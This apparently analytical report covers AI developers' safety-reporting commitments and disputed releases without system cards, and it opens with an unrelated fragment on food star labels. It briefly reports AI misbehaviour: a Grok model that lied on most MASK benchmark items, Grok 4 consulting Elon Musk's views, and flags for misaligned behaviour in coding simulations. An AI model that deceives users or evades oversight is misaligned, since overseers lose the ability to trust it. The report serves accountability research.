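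Lack of space on small packs is a more promising explanation, since sweets often come in small packs and tend to score badly. An auditor could test this by comparing a single chocolate bar with a family-size block of the same chocolate. If only the bar lacks stars, the reason may well be space. But this can't explain why Mondelēz had no stars on any of its products, unless they all came in small packs.

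An importer of European biscuits would need to add stickers or order a special print run to show the stars, which is a good reason to leave them off whatever the score. Low-scoring foods could still end up carrying stars less often if imports included an unusually large share of biscuits and confectionery, so it would help to compare only foods made in Australia.

Planned recipe changes may partly explain why companies label a smaller share of their unhealthy foods. A company that plans to cut the sugar in a two-star cereal has little reason to print two stars on the box for six months. But it should label the cereal once the new recipe earns a better score. Surveys found the same gap in 2017, 2019 and 2023, and most low-scoring foods were probably not waiting for a new recipe each time.

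The cost of a new label matters most for foods that sell slowly. Researchers cited in Progressive Grocer's *Study* estimated that changing about 250,000 food labels in the United States cost between $1.4 billion and $2.3 billion, or roughly $5,600 to $9,200 each. Adding stars to an Australian pack may cost much less. At $5,600, a new label adds about a tenth of a cent per pack for a food that sells five million packs and 56 cents for one that sells 10,000. This could help explain why uptake was only 16% outside the 20 largest companies, but it doesn't explain why a large company would label its cereals and leave out equally popular biscuits.

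Cost and a poor score can also combine to keep a label off a product. All five muesli makers faced the same 60-cent cost, but it deterred only those with the worst products. A poor rating is unlikely to bring in enough extra sales to pay for the new pack, so a company that blames cost for a missing label may be telling the truth even when its unlabelled products are its unhealthiest.

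## Which models have AI developers promised to report on?

In commitments made to the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI developers promised to report on their models. Several have made further promises in their own policies. Most of these promises cover only the most powerful models, but they differ on the baseline a model must exceed.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the US government. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists them, and the sixth is to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should describe the safety tests the company ran, the model's significant limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of attempts to make it misbehave.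 A company may withhold results on dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible.

Developers have promised to report on a release only if it is new, significant, public and within the commitments' scope, and the commitments don't define "significant". A model that only the company's staff use is not a public release, and a preview for a few selected customers may not be one either.

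The scope clause narrows the promise further, to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and gives GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of what a new model would have to beat. The signatories therefore owed no reports on models they were already selling. *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, likewise concluded that the commitments applied only to the next generation of models.

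"Current" could mean as of July 2023 or as of the day a company releases a model. If it means July 2023, a new model is covered if it is more powerful than GPT-4 and the others on the list, which is probably true of almost any language model that a major developer released in 2026. If it means release day, a model is covered only if it is the most powerful on the market, which could limit the pledge to a handful of models a year.

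Eight more companies signed in September 2023. Their version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), kept the reporting commitment word for word but changed the scope clause to cover models more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced by the company". *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists the eight as Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined in July 2024. The July 2023 clause would have required little of most of these companies, since a firm such as Salesforce was unlikely to build the world's most powerful model. It is unclear whether the new clause also applied to the original seven companies.

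Suppose the best model on the market scores 80 on a scale of overall ability, and a company called Birchwood, whose best model scores 50, releases one that scores 65. The September clause covers the new model because it beats Birchwood's previous best. If "current" means current on release day, the July clause does not cover it, because it is 15 points behind the market leader.

The reverse can also happen, because the July clause refers to released models and the September clause to models a company has "produced". Suppose Birchwood later builds a model that scores 95 and keeps it for its own staff, then releases another that scores 85. The July clause covers the released model because it is the best on the market. The September clause, read literally, does not cover it, because Birchwood has already produced a better model.

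There is no agreed scale for measuring a model's overall power, and the commitments don't explain how to decide which of two models is "overall more powerful". A version fine-tuned to find software flaws might be much better at hacking and no better at anything else. It could be more dangerous than the original without being more powerful overall, in which case the commitments wouldn't require a report on it. Wang and colleagues criticise the commitments for often being vague, and recommend that future ones specify what evidence would show that a company has kept its word.

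The companies also intended the commitments to last only until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force. California and the EU now have laws on frontier AI, so a company could argue that its promise has lapsed, at least in part.

### The Seoul commitments

The UK and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024. The 16 original signatories were the seven companies that made the White House commitments in July 2023, two that joined those commitments that September (Cohere and IBM), and seven newcomers: xAI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, Naver, G42, Zhipu.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) notes that more organisations had joined by February 2025.

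*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, applies to general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". It therefore covers a model that only equals the best on the market, whereas the July 2023 clause required the model to be better. Birchwood's 65-point model would still be excluded. The term "general-purpose" probably also excludes models that only make images or video.

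The signatories promised to publish a safety framework for managing severe risks before the next AI summit, in France. They also agreed to report publicly on the capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses of their models or systems, and to be open about how they manage risks in practice. But the commitments don't require a report for each release or set a deadline for such reports. A company must assess a frontier model's risks before deploying it, but could arguably meet the transparency promise with one report a year on all its models.

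Signatories may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". No outside body decides when this exception applies, so presumably the company does. The exception is broader than the one in the White House commitments, which did not mention commercial secrets. Signatories should still share the details with trusted parties such as their home governments. An outside auditor might therefore record a model as unreported even though a government had seen the results.

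By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published frameworks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by the research organisation METR. An older METR list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows six of the other eight as having published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Of the remaining two, IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

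### OpenAI's policies

OpenAI's main policy on severe risks is its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The company was still applying the framework's thresholds in September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its new model had reached the highest level for hacking. OpenAI may replace the framework, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting it.

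The framework requires tests for any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a danger threshold that existing safeguards don't address. This includes every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. It also includes agents (systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser) if they substantially advance what AI can do, including significant agents that only OpenAI's staff use. An existing model needs new tests if OpenAI changes how people can use it so much that earlier findings no longer apply, for example by letting them download it.

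Minor updates need tests only if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". The same applies to distilled models, which are usually smaller models trained to imitate larger ones. The rule is slightly circular, because OpenAI has to do some testing to find out how much a model's capability has increased.

Fine-tuned versions of a model below the "High" danger threshold ordinarily need no additional safety measures. This exemption may now apply to fewer models than it once did. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the family as High for both hacking risks and biological and chemical risks. Two of the three, Terra and Luna, are cheaper than the flagship, so a pledge that covered only flagships would have left them out.

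OpenAI promises to publish its test results only for "major deployments", a term it doesn't define. For each one, it will give the scope of its tests, the results in each risk area it tracks, and its reasons for deploying. It may redact or summarise this information to protect safety or intellectual property.

The framework therefore requires OpenAI to test more models than it has to report on publicly. If OpenAI built an unusually capable coding agent for its own researchers, it would have to test the agent and send the results to an internal safety committee. Employees could ask for a summary, but the public would probably learn nothing unless OpenAI considered the internal use a major deployment.

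In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets its legal duties in California and the EU. OpenAI said in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The new document is only partly a voluntary pledge, because it largely describes what the law requires. It is clearer about timing, however, as OpenAI states that it publishes details of its assessments in system cards or other reports "when a model launches".

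The document covers models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally. For the internal models, it covers only the risk that they will evade human oversight. Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It won't consider an update necessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, so it could keep postponing updates if it released models often enough. OpenAI may also run lighter tests when it updates a model, which would help with the circularity in the older framework, but it hasn't promised to run them every time.

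OpenAI has also proposed writing safety documents earlier. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce these documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI was still working on a framework for this. A later OpenAI page, *Managing frontier AI risk*, separates research, internal deployment and external deployment, and places tests of a model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) at the internal stage. Much of the evidence about a model could therefore exist well before its public launch.

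### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's main policy, version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), relies on periodic Risk Reports that can cover several models at once. This version, in effect since July 2026, sets rules for the reports' scope, timing, publication and outside review.

A new model can also trigger a publication between reports. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, an online summary of version 3.0, Anthropic must publish a discussion of any new model that is "significantly more capable" than those in the last Risk Report, explaining how the model changes the analysis of risk. A cheaper and weaker model would not trigger this requirement. Anthropic has since changed its rules on redactions and on the dates that each report covers, according to its *Risk Report* (2026).

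That August report covered Claude Mythos 5 and a model Anthropic called Model 2. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* described Model 2 as a more capable successor that the company was using heavily for its own work. The White House commitments cover only public releases, so they would have left Model 2 out.

Anthropic made this disclosure under a policy it wrote and can revise. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that Anthropic's separate compliance framework has "no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments".

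Anthropic has also made a promise with a fixed threshold. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a report on the risk of sabotage by each future frontier model "clearly exceeding" Opus 4.5's capabilities. A fixed threshold covers more models as the technology improves, whereas a promise tied to the best model of the day may never cover smaller ones. Anthropic promised to write these reports but not to publish them in full, and for Opus 4.6 it released what it called the external-facing version.

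### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

In December 2025, METR compared 12 frameworks, including those of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, though the companies may have changed them since. It found that nine of them, including Google DeepMind's and Meta's but not xAI's, set out when or how often the company would test its models. xAI's framework commits it to very little, because the company described it as containing thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize".

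METR identified nine elements that many of the policies share, such as danger thresholds, security for the models and conditions for halting a release. A promise to publish a report on each model is not a separate element, although a company might include one among its accountability measures. A company can therefore commit to testing every frontier model before release without promising to publish the results.

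The frameworks also differed in the dangers they tracked, which affected the models they covered. Meta's framework tracked cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, while Google DeepMind's also included harmful manipulation, the automation of AI research, and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. A model unusually good at manipulating people could therefore reach a danger threshold under Google DeepMind's framework but not under Meta's, which had no threshold for manipulation.

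Image generators are probably the clearest case of a product that the newer policies leave out, though the July 2023 commitments explicitly included them. A tool that only makes pictures is unlikely to help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer, so it probably does not need testing under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The framework does not track the tool's more obvious risks, such as convincing fake photographs.

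### What each promise includes

The table shows how the two sets of government commitments and the two most detailed company policies apply to seven kinds of release. Some entries are interpretations, because the promises rarely mention previews or reasoning modes by name. For example, OpenAI tests capabilities at the highest settings, so it might not need new tests for a reasoning mode that only gives users access to a setting it has already tested.

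Companies can also report more than they have clearly promised. OpenAI issued a system card for the GPT-5.6 preview, although its Preparedness Framework does not specify whether a preview counts as a major deployment.

The OpenAI column shows what the Preparedness Framework requires the company to test. Of these, only major deployments also require a public report. The Anthropic column shows what would trigger a published discussion under version 3.0 of its policy, except in the last row, which shows what its August 2026 Risk Report covered.

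| Kind of release | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | OpenAI (testing) | Anthropic (publication) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller models | Only if better than the industry's best (July) or the company's own best (September) | Only if they match the most advanced models | If they might reach a danger threshold that existing safeguards don't address | Only if significantly more capable than models in the last report |
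| Fine-tuned variants | Only if more powerful overall; a gain in one skill is not enough | Only if they match the most advanced models | Ordinarily no, if the original was below High and capability has not risen significantly | Only if significantly more capable than models in the last report |
| New reasoning modes | Unclear whether a mode is a new model | Unclear | If earlier findings no longer apply | Unclear |
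| Previews | Unclear whether a limited preview is public | Risk assessment before deployment, but no date for a public report | Yes, for frontier models | Unclear |
| Image and video models | Image models included in July; video not mentioned | Probably not, unless general-purpose | Probably not | Probably not |
| Agents | Unclear, because the scope clause mentions only models | Yes, if at the frontier | Yes, if they substantially advance the frontier | Unclear |
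| Models used only inside the company | No | Risk assessment yes, public report unclear | Significant agents, and some models during development | Yes, for at least Model 2 |

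## Which AI models were released without a safety report, or before it?

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. Google and xAI each released a flagship model that year before publishing a report on it. Reports on most major 2026 models are easy to find, but a few models have no report or got one only weeks after release.

The table shows five releases that critics disputed.

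| Model | Released | Safety report | Promise at stake | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Deep Research | Early 2025 | Weeks later | White House, G7 | None reported |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | About three weeks later | White House, G7, Seoul | Still a preview; fuller report once per family |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | No system card | White House | Not a frontier model |
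| xAI's Grok 4 | July 2025 | None at launch, model card in August | Seoul | None |
| Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think (update) | 12 February 2026 | None of its own | Google's own framework | The earlier model's tests applied |

The G7 promise is a voluntary code of conduct that followed a meeting of the G7 countries in Hiroshima in October 2023. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reports that companies that accepted the code agreed to publish what their advanced AI systems can and can't do, and which uses are appropriate. Like the White House and Seoul commitments, the code sets no deadline for these reports.

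Nolan and Kahn report that OpenAI released Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes up what it finds, weeks before publishing its system card. They don't report an explanation from the company. OpenAI arguably kept its word by eventually publishing the card, but people had already used the agent for weeks without it. Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, told Nolan and Kahn that such delays were particularly disappointing from companies that had volunteered to report.

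### "Not a frontier model"

OpenAI said it would not publish a safety report on GPT-4.1 because the model was "not a frontier model". Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, explain that OpenAI did not count it as one because its models that work through a problem in steps before answering, such as o3 and o4-mini, beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. But OpenAI was advertising GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, whose safety tests it had published.

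The explanation works under the White House commitments if they mean the frontier on release day, when OpenAI itself had stronger models than GPT-4.1, but not if they mean the frontier of July 2023, which GPT-4.1 was almost certainly ahead of. The Seoul commitments would probably exclude GPT-4.1.

The explanation also makes some sense as a judgement about danger, since a weaker model is unlikely to be dangerous if a stronger one isn't. But the White House reports were supposed to cover more than dangerous capabilities, and a model's rank on coding or mathematics benchmarks is a poor guide to how readily it refuses harmful requests.

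Anthropic has reported on models that it doesn't consider frontier models. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic said the model did not advance the company's capability frontier, but still published results from its pre-release tests. It rated the model's alignment risk as very low, though higher than for previous Sonnet models. A promise limited to frontier models would not have required Anthropic to disclose that increase, which customers upgrading from an older Sonnet might well want to know about.

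xAI used a similar argument to set aside one of its own safety limits. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, recounts that in August 2025 xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI's justification was that it had designed the model for coding, so the limit did not apply. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with agents, which act on their own. Since the score was public, this isn't a case of a missing report. But it shows how a company can narrow a promise after making it.

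### "Still a preview"

Google first offered Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model on 25 March 2025. PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development, points out that anyone could use it for free. On 2 April, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that model cards were "forthcoming". Google published a six-page model card about three weeks after the launch. The company said a more detailed technical report would follow when the final version was fully available, and called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate".

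Gemini 2.5 Pro was a public release in any ordinary sense, since Google was promoting it as its most capable model and offering it widely to American college students. Google called it a preview, and some limits on its use applied, but the White House commitments cover public releases and make no exception for experimental ones.

Google's stronger defence is that it had never promised a report by a particular day. Bankston was more concerned that the delay might mean Google had not finished its safety tests before the launch, or had finished them but was now holding back results until all its users had the model. Google's statement that it had tested the model beforehand only partly addresses this, because the card left out key results, such as whether testers could get bioweapon instructions from the model, so outsiders couldn't tell how complete the tests were.

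The dispute continued into the summer, when Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reported on a letter in which lawmakers called the delay a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments. They also complained that the card had no substantive detail on outside testing, and that Google would not confirm whether bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute had taken part. Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its commitments, including those from Seoul.

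Google has the better argument on timing, but the complaint about outside testing is stronger. Signatories had promised to explain whether and how outsiders such as governments help assess their models' risks, and Google had declined to answer a direct question about this.

An experimental model may also never become a final product. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a list of the company's cards, includes none for Gemini 2.0 Pro. The only explanation, in a footnote, is that Google released it as an experimental model. A developer that always waits for the final version before reporting will never report on such a model. Developers can report earlier, as OpenAI did with its system card for the limited preview of GPT-5.6.

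### "Once per model family"

Google DeepMind said in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) that it would publish one detailed technical report per model family. Individual models would still have cards, so the policy mainly limits how much detail is published about each model rather than how many models are covered. Bankston worried that the policy might also leave fine-tuned versions, such as those for coding or cybersecurity, without separate results.

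Google's later practice partly addresses this concern. The company lists separate model cards for Gemini 2.5 Computer Use and for various image, audio and robotics models. The promised technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), also describes two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite.

The White House commitments do not prevent a company from covering several models in one report, but this becomes a problem when the company adds models to the family after the report comes out. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety*, a web page that lists versions of the company's safety framework up to April 2026, offers a full safety report only for Gemini 3 Pro, which dates from November 2025. By April, Google had also released the more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose model card reports results more briefly.

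Readers who want to check Google DeepMind's reasoning have less to go on for Gemini 3.1 Pro than for Gemini 3 Pro. The *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* explains how the company chose the scenarios in which the model might help someone cause severe harm, and acknowledges that the estimates of that harm are highly uncertain. The Gemini 3.1 Pro model card gives a conclusion of a few sentences for each risk area and refers readers to the older report for more detail.

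### "The same underlying model"

On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini reasons at greater length about hard problems, but did not publish a safety report with the update. Google announced the update for subscribers to its AI Ultra plan in *Gemini 3 Deep Think*. The updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

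The Midas Project, the group behind Gallagher's article, tracks AI companies' safety policies. It asked Google whether the company had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied. When the Midas Project asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had conducted "additional safety evaluations" and had concluded that the launch was safe.

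On 19 February, seven days after the update, Google brought out Gemini 3.1 Pro and published a model card for it. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on the new model. If so, users had access to an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google cited tests of the previous model.

The published scores fit this suspicion but don't prove it. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), the new model scored 77.1% on the same puzzles without Deep Think. That is far closer to 84.6% than Gemini 3 Pro's score of 31.1% is. But extra reasoning time can also raise a score, and the figures don't show how much of the gain came from that extra time.

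Gallagher quotes a commitment in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) to run evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". A gain of more than 50 percentage points seems to qualify, whichever model Deep Think was using. Google said it had run some tests, and the quoted words don't require it to publish the results, so it may have kept the promise without giving the public any results to check.

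Google has a general reason for relying on tests of earlier models. For each dangerous capability, it sets an alert threshold somewhat below the level it considers critical. If a model stays under the alert threshold, Google assumes that models developed before the next scheduled tests won't reach the critical level. But Gemini 3 Pro had already exceeded the alert threshold for hacking, so Google ran extra hacking tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

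Most of the dangerous-capability results in the Gemini 3.1 Pro card are for Deep Think mode, and none reached a critical level. In hacking tests, the model did considerably worse with Deep Think than without it once Google accounted for the cost of running it. On AI research tasks, its average score was 1.27 times a human baseline, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. It also almost always passed three tests of situational awareness (roughly, how well a model understands its own circumstances) that no other model had passed consistently.

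If people were already using this model on 12 February, the lack of a report hid real differences between it and the model whose tests Google had cited, but nothing that Google considered critical.

Google had earlier treated Deep Think as a separate model and published a card for it, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), on 1 August 2025. The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* reported that the card detailed a comprehensive safety review. By November, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) described Deep Think as an optional setting of Gemini 3 Pro. The new description may explain why the February update had no card.

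Meta published a separate report on a similar mode, Muse Spark Contemplating, which builds on its Muse Spark model and coordinates several agents on one problem. Meta tested the mode for chemical and biological risks, hacking and loss of control, and concluded in the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* that it stayed at the same risk levels as Muse Spark. Google may have been right that its existing evaluations still applied to Deep Think, but Meta published the evidence for its equivalent claim.

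### Silence from xAI

xAI gave no explanation when it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, asked the company whether a system card existed or would appear, and it did not respond. xAI had signed the Seoul commitments but not the White House ones. Its model card for Grok 4 came in August.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at xAI's competitor Anthropic, called the lack of a report "reckless". Neither man was a neutral observer, but they didn't disagree that the results were missing.

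Marks also pointed to behaviour that xAI had not documented. Grok 4 sometimes searched for Elon Musk's opinions before answering political questions. After the launch, xAI acknowledged that the model did this when users asked what it thought, and said it had changed the model's instructions. A report at launch would have shown whether xAI had looked for this kind of behaviour, even if xAI might not have found it.

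### Releases in 2026

The following count covers language models released by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI between January and early November 2026. It relies mainly on the developers' websites and documents, with press reports and reference sites for some release dates. A model counts as having a report if its developer published a safety document or model card that covers it by name, even if the document also covers other models. The last column shows whether the document gives new results for the model or relies on tests of another model.

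| Developer | Model | Report | When it appeared | New tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Own card | By 6 February | Yes |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | A card each | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | One shared card | 9 June, day of release | Yes |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5 | Own card | 30 June | Yes |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | Own card | 24 July | Yes |
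| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | One shared card | 1 September | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Deep Think update | None of its own | – | In Gemini 3.1 Pro's card, a week later |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Own card | 19 February, day of release | Yes, but much refers to Gemini 3 Pro |
| Google DeepMind | Five Flash and Flash-Lite models | A card each | March to August | Unconfirmed |
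| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Own card | 2 September, day of release | Unconfirmed |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Argon | Own card | By 13 October | Unconfirmed |
| Meta | Muse Spark | Own report | Unconfirmed | Yes |
| Meta | Muse Spark Contemplating | Own report | Unconfirmed | Yes |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | Own report | 9 July | Yes |
| Meta | Muse Glimmer | Own card | Unconfirmed | Yes |
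| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 and 1.3 | None found | – | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex | Own report | February | Yes |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Shared cards | At preview and at wider release | Yes |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Own card | Unconfirmed | Yes |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Terra | Addendum to Astra's card | By early November | Unconfirmed |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 | Own card | 7 April, 49 days after beta | Yes |
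| xAI | Grok 4.3 | None found | – | – |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | Own card, mainly on capabilities | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | Own card | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

These cases are not enough to calculate a coverage rate, because the list of releases is incomplete and some of it comes from the safety reports themselves. The table could therefore omit a model that a developer released quietly and never reported on.

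Google DeepMind has the most useful public list of model cards. By 5 November it had 27 entries with a 2026 date, including image, music, video and robotics models. A few, such as the one for the video model Veo 3, are revised cards for older products. The list gives only the date of each card's latest version, so it can't show on its own whether Google published the card on time. SiliconANGLE's *Google introduces Gemini 3.1 Pro model for advanced reasoning tasks* (2026) and Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) confirm that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash came out on the dates of their cards. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, but its card is dated 13 October, which could be when Google first published it or when it revised it.

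The cards also depend on each other. In ten sections of the Gemini 3.1 Pro card, including those on training data, known limitations and safety policies, Google refers readers to the card for Gemini 3 Pro. The chain is longer for the cheaper Flash models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) says the model is based on Gemini 3.7 Flash. That model came from 3.6 Flash, which came from 3.5 Flash, which came from 3 Flash. If each Flash card relies on the previous one as much as the 3.1 Pro card does, a reader needs five cards to understand the newest model.

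Gaps in OpenAI's reporting would be harder to spot, because in early November its deployment safety page displayed only its eight latest safety documents. One was a card for ChatGPT Images 2.6, which OpenAI's Preparedness Framework probably didn't require the company to test.

OpenAI's documents also differ in how much they repeat earlier ones. *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, says that the model's safeguards are largely the same as those in two earlier cards. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI did substantial new work. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as OpenAI's Sol model.

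Meta reported on both major and minor releases, at least until July. In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta judged the remaining risks of using the model in its Meta AI assistant acceptable. It then tested the next version. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) records that this version reached the "high risk" level in at least one area before Meta added safeguards, so a small change in version number doesn't guarantee a low-risk model. *Muse Glimmer 30B*, Meta's card for a smaller model, also includes results for chemical and biological risks, hacking and loss of control.

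Meta's developer page *Muse Spark 1.3* also lists versions 1.2 and 1.3. A web search found no safety report on either, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because Meta may have published one under another name or in another document.

xAI's clearest delay was with Grok 4.20. The company released a beta on 17 February, according to *Grok 4.20 pushes xAI’s truth-first bet*, an article on a small news site, and published its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) on 7 April. If the beta date is right, the wait was more than twice as long as for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The card is fairly broad, covering malicious use, loss of control, hacking, manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google offered xAI's next flagship in preview from 27 May, according to Google Cloud's *Grok 4.3*, but a search found no safety report from xAI on that model.

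A model card may also contain little about safety. systems-analysis.ru's *Grok (xAI)* dates the release of Grok 4.5 to 8 July. xAI wrote that the primary purpose of its card for the model was to detail the model's capabilities, meaning its strengths and limitations. An auditor who counted any model card as a safety report would include Grok 4.5, but one who required published safety tests would first have to check whether xAI had published any. For Grok 4.6, xAI said that its results came from the final deployed version unless it stated otherwise. This is good practice because tests of an earlier version may miss changes made just before release.

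### One card for two models

Anthropic published at least seven cards covering nine of the models in the table. It lists the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 cards on its website. The count excludes the cards for Opus 4.8, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, which all appear in the independent list *Anthropic models*. Like Sonnet 5, Opus 5 had its own card even though it wasn't the company's most capable model. In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, Anthropic said the model was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and reported separate alignment tests.

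Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one system card because they share one underlying model. Fable 5 is available to the public, while Anthropic restricts access to Mythos 5. The company continued this arrangement with version 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model, with extra safeguards in Fable to block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity.

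One document for both Fable and Mythos seems reasonable. Tests of Mythos can show what the model can do with fewer restrictions, and Fable should be no more dangerous. But those tests can't show whether Fable's extra safeguards work or whether they also block harmless requests, so Fable needs some tests of its own. Readers must also be able to tell which results belong to which model. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two days after publishing it, because figures in three sections had "Mythos" where they should have had "Fable".

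A company can also publish a system card on time and a more detailed report later. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 shows that the card was public by 6 February and that Anthropic published a separate sabotage risk report on 10 February. The card at first said Anthropic had promised such reports for all future models that exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. Anthropic then corrected this to "all future frontier models", to match the original wording of its promise. The word "frontier" could exclude a model such as Sonnet 5, which may well be more capable than Opus 4.5 but did not advance Anthropic's frontier.

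## What do studies comparing AI companies show about coverage?

Several well-known comparisons of AI companies score each company on a single model, usually its flagship. They show how much each company discloses about that model, but not how many of its other models have safety reports. Studies that sample many products come closer to measuring coverage. They found a model card for nearly every popular downloadable model, but for only nine of 14 leading image and video generators. Many of the cards contain little about safety tests.

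### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues checked how well 16 companies had kept their 2023 commitments to the White House. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point if it had published enough evidence by 31 December 2024 to show that it had met the indicator. The researchers did not count leaks, press reports or outside analysis.

Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, 480 scores each, and agreed on 75.6% of them. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. The team attributes much of the disagreement to the commitments' vague wording and to large differences in how detailed the companies' documents were.

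The average score across the 16 companies was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points out of 30. Apple scored lowest, with four, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

Seven of the indicators concern the promise to publish reports on models. Companies averaged 64% on these, but the scores for individual indicators were very uneven:

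| What the company had to report | Companies that did, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| The model's capabilities | 16 |
| Inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Limitations | 12 |
| Appropriate uses | 12 |
| Risks to society, such as bias | 7 |
| Safety evaluations | 5 |
| Results of adversarial testing (attempts to make the model misbehave) | 5 |

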